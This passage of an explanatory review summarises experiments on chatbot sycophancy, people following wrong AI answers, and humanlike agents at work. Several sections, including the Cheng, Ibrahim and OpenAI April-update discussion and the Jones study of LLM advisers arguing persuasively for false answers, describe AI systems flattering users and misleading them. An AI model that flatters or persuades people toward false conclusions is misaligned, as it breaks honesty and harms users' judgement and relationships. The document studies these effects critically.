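Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering version of the chatbot sided with users about as often as leading commercial models do. All participants then rated how right they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1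 to 7.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

*Figures are the average after a flattering reply minus the average after a critical one.*

Flattery also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, with 50 per cent doing so after a flattering reply and 75 per cent after a critical one. This may be because flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

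People nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live chat, they trusted its abilities and integrity more and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Some described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment with human and AI labels, flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. An adviser can therefore gain influence by seeming impartial, even if it doesn't seem like a friend.

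These experiments are good causal evidence that agreement and criticism affect people's judgements differently. They didn't include a neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. They therefore can't show how much flattery raised participants' confidence and how much criticism lowered it. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some people may have been right to refuse to apologise. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and intention to return, measured after one session, which is far short of emotional dependence.

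The study also doesn't show that flattery made anyone fail at a goal. Participants did not report whether they wanted to save the relationship, and the researchers did not check later whether they had saved it. Still, someone who asks whether they behaved badly presumably wants an honest answer.

Agreement might do more damage over a long conversation, because each reply becomes part of the text the model responds to. Dohnány and colleagues tested this idea in about 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six manners. Over ten turns, paranoia in either one tended to increase paranoia in the other. This is evidence about how the model adapts, but a real user might respond differently than a simulated one.

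### Tone and content

In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied style separately from content, making the reply either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. Style had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Its only significant effect was that flattery raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the style was warm. With 804 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but whether the reply took the person's side clearly mattered much more than its tone.

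This result is compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did little by itself when the content stayed the same, but when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, the content got worse. Warmth may therefore harm users mainly by making the chatbot agree with them or make mistakes. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector is consistent with this, since it made their model more sycophantic as well as warmer.

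If that is right, mind attribution need not be involved. Dohnány and colleagues consider emotional relationships with chatbots a serious danger, but they concede that there is limited direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more open to a chatbot's influence. An experiment could test both routes by giving people real questions and randomly assigning them an original model, a warm one, or the original model's answers in a warm tone. The third group would show whether tone alone made people follow wrong answers more often.

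### Why user ratings reward agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. Dohnány and colleagues argue that these ratings are a poor measure of what is good for users in the long run. People prefer information that supports what they already believe, and validation feels good. A model trained on their ratings may therefore learn to validate people even when they are wrong. Dohnány and colleagues call this proxy failure and compare it to judging a society's wellbeing by its GDP.

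Both OpenAI's April update and Cheng and colleagues' experiments fit this argument. In the experiments, people rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, although the flattery made them less willing to apologise. A company choosing between the two chatbots on those ratings alone would have picked the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, and call for regulators to require tests for it before release.

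Users do not always reward flattery. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, partly because of user feedback, even though early testers had seemed to like it. OpenAI also considers the thumbs-down useful because it often marks a real mistake. Ratings may also depend on when a company asks for them, since relationship-seeking chatbots lost much of their lead in engagement during Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

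Users can also rate a warm response lower when the warmth replaces an answer they needed, but only if they notice. A person with a broken spreadsheet will soon discover that the formula in a friendly reply doesn't work. Someone who asks about a medicine or a quarrel may never learn that the answer was bad. If so, their rating can only reflect how it felt to read.

### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

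People can be both kind and honest, and nothing obviously prevents a language model from writing text that is both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two ways to train for this. Developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, so that a kind but false answer scores badly, or they could train models on examples of warm disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. The researchers did not test either method and consider it an open question whether these methods would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

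OpenAI's updated GPT-5 is a partly encouraging case. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that the August version was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. In October, OpenAI trained the model to be friendly to attached users while encouraging them to see other people. A model can therefore learn to make an unwelcome suggestion in a kind tone, at least in conversations like those it was trained on. But these tests did not measure whether warmth made the model's factual answers worse.

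OpenAI has since made ChatGPT warmer again. It says feedback from GPT-4o's users helped shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it lets people choose a "Friendly" style or adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also credit user feedback for changes to the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant, released in 2026. OpenAI's retirement announcement presents the warmth settings as a matter of choice and gives no error rates for them. Running Ibrahim and colleagues' questions at each setting would show whether a friendlier manner makes the answers less accurate.

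All five models in the warmth experiment date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. A model that makes fewer mistakes passes fewer on to users, but knowing more may not make it less sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept most of their knowledge, as measured by standard tests, but still gave more wrong answers to open-ended questions.

### What the developers' rules require

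OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and in October 2025 the company made it more explicit that ChatGPT should support and respect users' relationships with other people. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. It should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about the person is.

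Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, whether reliance is acceptable also depends on the user's goals. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and can reasonably leave the work to Claude. If they have said they want to improve their skills, the same help could work against them. For people who rely on Claude emotionally, the constitution recommends giving support while helping them find other sources of it. This is a better standard than minimising use, but a model can apply it only if it knows or can infer what the user wants.

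Writing rules for a model does not guarantee that it will follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to what users liked.

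## Following wrong AI answers: the cost in accuracy and motivation

Training a chatbot to sound warm can make it less accurate, but its mistakes lower users' accuracy only if users follow them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people follow wrong AI answers and how this affects their accuracy. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, in a university laboratory and online.

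The experiments did not vary the chatbot's name, tone or any other humanlike cue, and participants were not asked whether they thought it had a mind. The experiments therefore test only the last part of the claim, that overreliance makes people worse at what they are trying to do.

### The bat and the ball

Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, which *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) uses as its example, the task is to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.

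The ball costs 5 cents. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10 and 2*x* = 0.10. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Shaw and Nave reworded their puzzles because many people already know the originals. They placed a GPT-4o chatbot beside each puzzle, and participants could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

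In the bat-and-ball problem, a faulty reply might subtract $1.00 from $1.10 and conclude that the ball costs 10 cents. Someone working alone might have felt unsure about 10 cents and checked it. After reading the reply, they have a second opinion that matches their first thought and a subtraction that looks like proof. Even someone who had worked out the correct answer, 5 cents, may start to doubt it. People who ask the chatbot before thinking about the problem may never notice there was anything to check.

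Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as a long division, but stays in charge of the problem.

### How much accuracy people lost

The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom worked without a chatbot and got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

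The last figure overstates the chatbot's harm. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so many of those who followed it would have been wrong without it. A better estimate comes from the comparison with the group that had no chatbot, which shows that a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, although people opened it on only 52.8 per cent of those puzzles. If an unopened chatbot had no effect, opening a faulty one lowered accuracy by about 14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27 points. Roughly one consultation in four with a faulty chatbot therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one. By the same reasoning, opening an accurate chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 points.

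People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 per cent on average compared with 65.3 per cent for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more faulty answers. This matters because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

The loss of accuracy is clear, since the researchers randomised whether the chatbot was right. "Surrender" is harder to establish, because the experiments recorded what people answered, not how much they thought. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever a person accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot, even if that person had already made the same mistake or had read the justification carefully and found it convincing.

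### Time limits, money and feedback

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People under the time limit who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent of puzzles right when it was accurate and 12.1 per cent when it was faulty. They chose to use it, so they may have differed from the other participants in other ways. Still, an accurate chatbot evidently helps people most when they are short of time, which is also when they are least able to notice that a chatbot is wrong.

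In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot accurate | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback also led people to reject 42.3 per cent of wrong advice, up from 20.0 per cent. Shaw and Nave conclude that these measures reduce cognitive surrender without eliminating it.

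The table, however, does not show that payment and feedback reduced the damage from a faulty chatbot. They helped people at least as much when they had no chatbot. A faulty chatbot left people 11.7 points below their unaided score in the ordinary condition, and 18.7 points below it with payment and feedback. The difference between these two gaps could easily be chance, because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. People may have rejected more bad advice mainly because they solved more puzzles themselves.

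### Advisers that are wrong every time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users stop listening to an adviser that keeps giving them bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an LLM adviser. The LLM was instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true.

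In the first two experiments, the adviser answered all, half or none of the first four questions correctly. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant and was correct about half the time. The table shows how often participants ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Participants saw the correct answers | Participants did not see them |
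|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

In two separate experiments, each with fewer than 130 students, participants received advice on four questions and then on a fifth that they had felt very unsure about. In one, participants saw the correct answers and trusted a bad adviser less, though most still followed it. In the other, they did not see the correct answers, and they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times.

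A third experiment, with 420 students, fixed both weaknesses. The researchers randomised who saw the correct answers, and for the fifth question they chose the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. On that question, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with the adviser and saw the correct answers, 67 per cent gave in to an adviser with a perfect record, but only 21 per cent gave in to one that had always been wrong. Among those who talked with it without seeing the correct answers, 38 per cent gave in to the adviser with a perfect record and 48 per cent to the one that had always been wrong, which was not a significant difference. Nearly half of the students who unknowingly had an always-wrong adviser therefore gave up a right answer in which they had been about 95 per cent confident on average.

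Jones and colleagues infer that people start out trusting an LLM and lose that trust only when they see evidence of its errors. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 out of 7), but this suspicion did not make them follow it less.

An ordinary chatbot is less dangerous than this adviser in one respect, because it isn't instructed to defend false answers. But users outside a laboratory rarely see the correct answer a minute later. Someone who follows bad career advice may discover the mistake only years later, or may blame something else.

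### Human advisers were less persuasive

In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with ordinary people given the same instructions to persuade. Participants did not know whether their adviser was a person or an LLM, and everyone saw the correct answers. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, participants ended up with the LLM's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's answer 65 per cent of the time. When the adviser and participant disagreed on the first question, before the adviser had a track record, participants ended up with the LLM's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent.

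This weakens the idea that chatbots gain influence mainly by seeming human, since real humans had less influence. About half of the participants with a human adviser thought the adviser was an AI, and they were about as easy to persuade as those who thought it was a person. More likely, the LLM argued better. Its messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59 per cent of its conversations, compared with 13 per cent for the humans. Because of this difference in skill, the experiment also cannot show whether a humanlike manner adds to the influence of good arguments.

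One humanlike habit, flattery, did correlate with persuasion. When an LLM flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant later gave in were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers did not randomise flattery, so it may not have been the cause. Flattery was also not essential to persuasion, because GPT-5 flattered people in only 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

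### Goals written by an AI

Relying on an AI can do harm even when its output is good. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) studied people's personal goals, such as those they might set at New Year. They asked 470 US adults to write at least 100 words about the past year. About half then wrote three goals of their own. For each of the others, GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on their reflection, which the participant retyped word for word so that both groups typed a similar amount.

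The AI's goals were better written. Another AI model graded every goal on whether it was specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. The AI's goals averaged 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for people's own goals. Human raters who graded a sample of 90 goals also found a large difference.

People cared less about the better goals. They rated their sense of ownership at 4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for people who had written their own, and their commitment at 4.53, compared with 6.05. They also felt less capable of achieving the goals, although the researchers had predicted that clearer goals would make people at least as confident.

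Two weeks later, 332 participants answered a follow-up survey. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8 per cent reported acting on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6 per cent of those with AI-written goals. Those who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately. Participants counted as acting on a goal if they reported taking at least one concrete step, so the study doesn't show who achieved more in the end.

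Chi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to ownership. People who felt more ownership at the start were more likely to act later, and this accounted statistically for 32 per cent of the effect on action. But the researchers randomised who wrote the goals, not how much ownership people felt, so ownership may not be the cause. The AI may also have chosen the wrong goals, because it had read only a short account of each person's past year and had not asked what they wanted next. People with AI-written goals were less likely to agree that the goals reflected what they truly wanted, which is consistent with a poor fit.

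An experiment could separate these explanations by having people choose their goals first and then letting an AI improve the wording for half of the people. Adding a group whose goals came from a human coach would show whether the problem is specific to AI or occurs with any goal that comes from someone else. Participants also could not reject or edit the AI's suggestions, though most people using such a tool could.

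The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger for people with little general confidence in their abilities than for people with high confidence. Chi and colleagues think the less confident group is the most likely to ask an AI for help, so they recommend tools that ask questions and suggest changes to a goal the user has drafted. They have not tested this design. In a related study they cite, people made more progress over two weeks with an AI career coach than with no support, but no more than with a written questionnaire that prompted similar reflection.

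### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Chatbots could make their errors easier to catch. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard two-choice questions, each with an answer from Theta, the invented AI system also used in Chen and colleagues' video experiment. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations.

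| What came with Theta's answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Score if AI is right 50% of the time | Score if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

*The last two columns apply the earlier formula for a person's score to the rates in the first two.*

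Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone reduced overreliance by ten points and also helped people accept right answers, so they are the best choice for a system that, like Theta, is wrong half the time. If a system were right 90 per cent of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, giving both explanations and sources would produce the highest score, because missing right answers would lower the score more than accepting the occasional wrong one.

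Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0 per cent right, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who saw the links but did not click. This difference may partly reflect careful people clicking more. Even those who clicked were usually wrong, although the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. A chatbot that cites irrelevant pages could therefore reassure users without giving them a way to find the mistake.

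People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to do so. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones.

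Only three questions produced contradictions, so something else about those questions could explain the difference. However, the contradictions that Chen and colleagues planted also reduced agreement, but did not make people more accurate.

### Arguing against itself when trust is high

Another approach is to change what the assistant shows according to how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had members of the public answer science questions and doctors diagnose written cases. Each person made 30 decisions, each time choosing an answer, seeing the AI's recommendation, choosing again, learning the correct answer and rating their trust in the AI.

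Doctors made different mistakes when they trusted the AI too much than when they trusted it too little. They accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers then had the assistant give reasons for its recommendation when users' trust was low, and reasons why it might be wrong when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (both overreliance and underreliance) by up to 38 per cent and improved decision accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced overreliance, but pausing did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

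These are the best results across several comparisons, each with only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public per condition, so a larger trial might well find smaller benefits. The method also requires a measure of how much the user trusts the assistant. Participants reported their trust after every decision, which few people would put up with in daily use, and the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour. Participants also learned the correct answer each time. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that without this feedback, a user's trust may have little relation to how good the assistant is, and the assistant may be unable to detect whether that trust is too high.

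### When following the AI is reasonable

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". People who know that a system is usually right can reasonably follow it without checking every answer, just as they follow a good doctor.

Their first experiment strongly supports this argument. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it averaged about 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for those without it. If people used a chatbot of accuracy *a* in the same way, they would score 31.5 + 39.5*a* per cent. This exceeds the unaided score whenever *a* is above about 0.36, so for puzzles this tricky, even a rather inaccurate chatbot would be better than none.

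Overreliance also lowers accuracy less as models improve. With a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, the same people would score about 69.0 per cent, or 69.7 per cent if its wrong answers did them no harm. That difference is less than one point, compared with about seven points when the chatbot is right half the time. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so the losses in these experiments are weak evidence of how often such models mislead people today.

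An average can hide serious errors, since one wrong answer about a drug dose can outweigh a hundred right ones about train times. A chatbot's errors are also not spread evenly. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more of them when the user was sad or already mistaken. Following a system that is right 95 per cent of the time is sensible only if the user has some idea which answers are likely to be wrong, and the participants' confidence did little to help them identify those answers.

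People may also want to learn from a task, as well as get the right answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Calculators and search engines saved effort without the same loss of knowledge. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that generative AI can take over the reasoning, which the other tools left to the student.

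The people in Chi and colleagues' experiment received better-written goals than they would have produced themselves but acted on them less, so a more accurate model would not necessarily have helped them.

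## Humanlike agents during study and work: direct tests of performance

The experiments on wrong answers measured accuracy but did not vary the chatbot's manner. Researchers in a smaller group of experiments made a robot, an on-screen character or an AI assistant more humanlike or more supportive, then measured how well people did a task. Most of these experiments involve no wrong advice, so they mainly test whether humanlike cues affect performance in ways other than overreliance.

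Researchers have proposed several ways a humanlike agent could affect people's performance during study and work. Its company and encouragement might motivate people to keep working, but its face or talkativeness might distract them. People might avoid asking it for help if it seems like someone who could think them stupid. They might also spend working time on small talk with it, as they would with a colleague.

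### A robot that keeps students company

*Motivating Students' Self-study with Goal Reminder and Emotional Support* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot could motivate 74 Purdue University students during self-study. Each student brought their own work and studied for two hours beside NAO, a small humanoid robot that a researcher controlled remotely. The robot first helped the student set a specific goal, such as solving three programming problems. It then pretended to read a book on a tablet, turning the virtual pages with its arm.

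For 21 students, the robot did nothing more unless they spoke to it. For the other 53, it spoke when the student dozed, picked up a phone or looked frustrated, or when half an hour had passed since its last remark. About half of these 53 students heard reminders of their goal, and the rest heard encouragement, such as "You're making great progress on your reading!"

The researchers watched video from 30 seconds before and after each remark. Students who were distracted when the robot spoke were back at work soon after 30 of 40 reminders and 31 of 37 encouraging remarks. However, distracted students often return to work by themselves, and the researchers did not record how often this happened with the quiet robot. The robot also asked students to fill in a short survey after every remark, which interrupted them again.

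The robot's remarks made no significant difference to whether students reached their goals (*p* = .88).

| Robot's behaviour | Fell short of goal | Met goal | Exceeded goal | Met or exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5 | 7 | 9 | 76% |
| Goal reminders | 8 | 9 | 9 | 69% |
| Encouragement | 7 | 7 | 13 | 74% |

This null result is weak evidence about harm because the groups were so small. Compared with the quiet robot, encouragement could have resulted in anywhere from 27 fewer to 22 more students per hundred reaching their goal. The researchers also recruited the quiet-robot group separately and paid them $20 instead of $40, so those students may have differed from the others. Nobody studied without a robot, so the experiment cannot show whether studying with a humanlike companion is better than studying alone.

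Students treated the encouraging robot more socially than the one that gave reminders, for example by thanking it or asking what it was reading. The quiet robot fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Reminders may have made the robot seem more like an alarm clock, and encouragement may have added little.

Students who treated the robot socially were also more likely to reach or exceed their goals. Cho and colleagues present this as a sign that seeing the robot as a social partner matters for achievement. But they looked for social behaviour partly at the end of the session, when students knew how their work had gone. Students who had just finished a problem set were probably more inclined to be friendly to the robot, for example by giving it two thumbs up.

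Cho and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal in which a robot that helped people manage their weight changed their behaviour more and kept them engaged for longer than a computer or a paper programme did. The robot had a physical body as well as a social manner, so a chatbot might not have the same effect.

### Closeness during a tedious job

In teaching software, the "persona effect" refers to the hoped-for motivating effect of a lifelike on-screen character, which can improve students' opinion of a lesson. In *Exploring user experience and performance of a tedious task through human–agent relationship*, Zhou, Bian and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a character could also improve boring work. They built a virtual assembly line on the walls of a room. A parcel appeared every six seconds, and participants pressed the number key for its type, 72 times per round.

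Sixteen students each worked four rounds, each with a different virtual partner. The partner looked and sounded like either a robot or a person, and either kept quiet or responded to the student. The responsive partner praised the student after six correct parcels in a row, gave a warning after a mistake, and commented on the student's choices in staged events, such as a colleague's suggestion that they leave early and have fun.

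Students felt closer to the responsive partners than to the quiet ones (5.47 compared with 3.44 out of 10). A human face and voice made no significant difference to closeness. This fits the ten-country project, where people who described a chatbot as humanlike mostly pointed to how it conversed. Neither responsiveness nor a human face and voice significantly affected how accurately students sorted the parcels.

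In a second experiment with 16 other students, the partner commented only on good decisions or only on bad ones. Students felt closer to the partner that commented on good decisions, but they sorted equally well with both.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a responsive partner can build a relationship without interfering with the work. They suggest that sorting parcels leaves people with attention to spare. In the first experiment, students wore a headband that estimates attention from brain activity, and their scores were slightly lower with responsive partners (43.1 compared with 45.9 out of 100). The partner may therefore have distracted students from a job that was too easy for the distraction to affect their accuracy. If so, the same chatter could lower accuracy in a harder job, but the researchers did not test one.

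The experiments were also too small to show that the partner was harmless. With 16 people trying every version, they could reliably detect only effects on accuracy of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, measured on the differences between each person's own scores. A few students called the task too easy, and if most students sorted nearly every parcel correctly, there was little accuracy to gain or lose. The responsive partner also gave useful warnings as well as company, and any benefit from the warnings could have hidden a loss from distraction.

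### Robots with eyes

Distraction is simpler to test with factory robots, because designers can add a face without changing what the robot does. Rethink Robotics put animated eyes on its robots Baxter and Sawyer, supposedly to make the people working beside them more comfortable.

Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *The robot eyes don't have it*, describe earlier research that gave little support to this idea. Linda Onnasch and Clara Hildebrandt switched the face of a real one-armed Sawyer robot on and off, and found that the face improved neither people's performance nor their opinion of the robot. In a meta-analysis, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Onnasch also found no positive effect of humanlike robot design on task performance, although effects on behaviour varied greatly between studies. The lack of an average benefit does not show that humanlike design does harm. Such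 design might help in some jobs and get in the way in others.

In a virtual reality experiment by Pilacinski and colleagues, 38 people took tools from a two-armed Baxter robot 40 times. The robot's eyes were on or off, and it was either close enough to touch the participants or further away. When its eyes were on, participants trusted the robot slightly more, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, but took longer to complete the task, mainly when the robot was further away.

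People could take the tool at any point while the robot held it out, so those who saw the eyes may have paused to watch them, or waited politely for the robot to finish. In either case, the humanlike cue would have slightly slowed the task. But the evidence for the delay is borderline (*p* = .045), and completion time was one of three objective measures, along with pulse and pupil size.

Participants' pupils were smaller when the robot had eyes, which Pilacinski and colleagues interpret as a sign of less comfortable collaboration. But the eyes appeared on a screen that was otherwise off, so the pupils may have shrunk in response to its light.

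These results are only indirectly relevant to chatbots, which have no eyes to follow. But they show that a real increase in trust can occur without better performance.

### Fear of looking stupid

*Don't Want to Look Dumb?* (Kim, Zhang and Park, 2017) provides stronger evidence that a humanlike cue can lower performance. Many earlier studies had found that people ask a computerised helper for more help when it has humanlike features. The researchers suspected that people might instead ask a humanlike helper for less help when they felt their ability was being judged.

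Participants solved word puzzles that supposedly measured intelligence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Will I Look Dumb?* gives the example of finding a word that goes with "room", "blood" and "salts" (the answer is "bath"). Hints came from a computer icon that either had a face and a speech bubble or looked like an ordinary computer.

In an online experiment, 187 people automatically received hints on the harder puzzles. Those who believed that intelligence is fixed felt more embarrassed when the hints came from an icon with a face. The face had no such effect on people who believed that intelligence can grow.

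The second experiment tested whether this affected performance. The researchers gave 171 university students made-up science articles that presented intelligence as either fixed or changeable, then let them choose whether to see each hint. Among students who read that intelligence was fixed, those with the humanlike helper used fewer hints and got more puzzles wrong than those with the plain one. The helper's appearance made no difference to hint use or errors among students who read that intelligence was changeable.

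This is good causal evidence because the researchers both influenced what students believed about intelligence and varied the helper. Fear of being judged explains the result better than distraction does, since a distracting face should have bothered both groups. But each combination of article and helper had only about 43 students, so the result needs repeating in a larger sample.

Students did worse because they turned down useful help, which is the opposite of overreliance. Making them warier of the helper would not have solved this. They needed a less humanlike helper or less reason to feel embarrassed.

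Feeling judged does not always hurt performance. One student in the self-study experiment said it felt as if the robot was "staring and judging me", and that this motivated them to finish their work. The pressure may help when a task only requires persistence but hurt when doing well requires admitting that one is stuck, though this is a guess based on one comment and one experiment. Kim, Zhang and Park's helper was also a simple icon that predated LLMs, and students who ask chatbots for help every day may no longer feel embarrassed in front of one.

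### The personality of an AI co-worker

Few experiments vary an LLM assistant's personality and measure the work people produce with it. In the largest covered here, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 1,258 people in the United States 40 minutes to make online ads for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked with an AI agent, running on GPT-4o, that could chat, rewrite the text, and choose or generate pictures. The person decided when to submit an ad. Participants had a chance of a $100 bonus for producing many good ads.

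Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers used prompts to randomly set each trait to high or low in the AI, and measured the same traits in participants with a short questionnaire. Another 1,168 people then rated the 7,266 finished ads.

On average, an extraverted AI led to better text and a conscientious one to worse text. Agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth, had no such overall effect, but the more conscientious people were, the worse their ads turned out with an agreeable AI compared with a disagreeable one. Ju and Aral estimated this effect at 0.29 standard deviations of rated quality.

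That figure is the difference between an agreeable AI's effects on people at the two ends of the conscientiousness scale, not the loss a conscientious person suffers from using one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreeable AI improves ads by 0.10 standard deviations for the least conscientious people and worsens them by 0.19 for the most conscientious. The difference is 0.29, but most people are somewhere in the middle and would gain or lose much less.

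The chat logs contain a possible explanation for the effect. Another language model labelled the messages, and by its labels, agreeable AIs working with conscientious people questioned them slightly less and took direction slightly more. A conscientious person may have benefited from a partner who objected to a weak headline. This pattern resembles the sycophancy that came with warmth in other experiments. However, the researchers looked for the explanation after finding the effect, and they did not vary the AIs' objections independently of their agreeableness.

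The experiment provides weaker evidence against warmth than it may appear to. Its largest effect came from pairing extraverted people with a conscientious AI, a pairing with no obvious connection to warmth. A disagreeable AI also has a humanlike personality, so the experiment compared humanlike manners with each other and not with a plain, machinelike version. The prompts changed the AI's measured style only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations for each trait. Products with much stronger personalities could have larger or different effects.

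Participants did not seem to notice a poor pairing. No combination of personalities significantly affected their ratings of teamwork after correction for the number of tests. Because the month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI relied on people's ratings of helpfulness, it could have missed a loss of this kind.

Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the ads on the social network X to see whether quality mattered to the public. A rise of one standard deviation in the rated quality of the text went with a 7.0 per cent higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click). They calculate that even the largest pairing effect would change this rate by only about 2.7 per cent, or roughly 136 clicks per 100,000 views instead of 140 at the experiment's average rate. That difference would matter to an advertiser with a large budget but to few individual users.

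### Time spent on social talk

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), from the same project, also compares the 1,258 people who worked with an AI to 976 who worked with another person, which helps to show what happens when people treat an AI like a colleague. Nobody was told which kind of partner they had, but 94.5 per cent of those with an AI who were asked afterwards and answered had guessed correctly.

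A language model classified participants' messages as either task-related or social and emotional. The reported differences imply that about 57 per cent of messages to human partners were social or emotional, compared with about 47 per cent of messages to the AI. People were therefore still quite sociable towards a partner that most of them believed was a machine, much as Nass's participants were polite to desktop computers.

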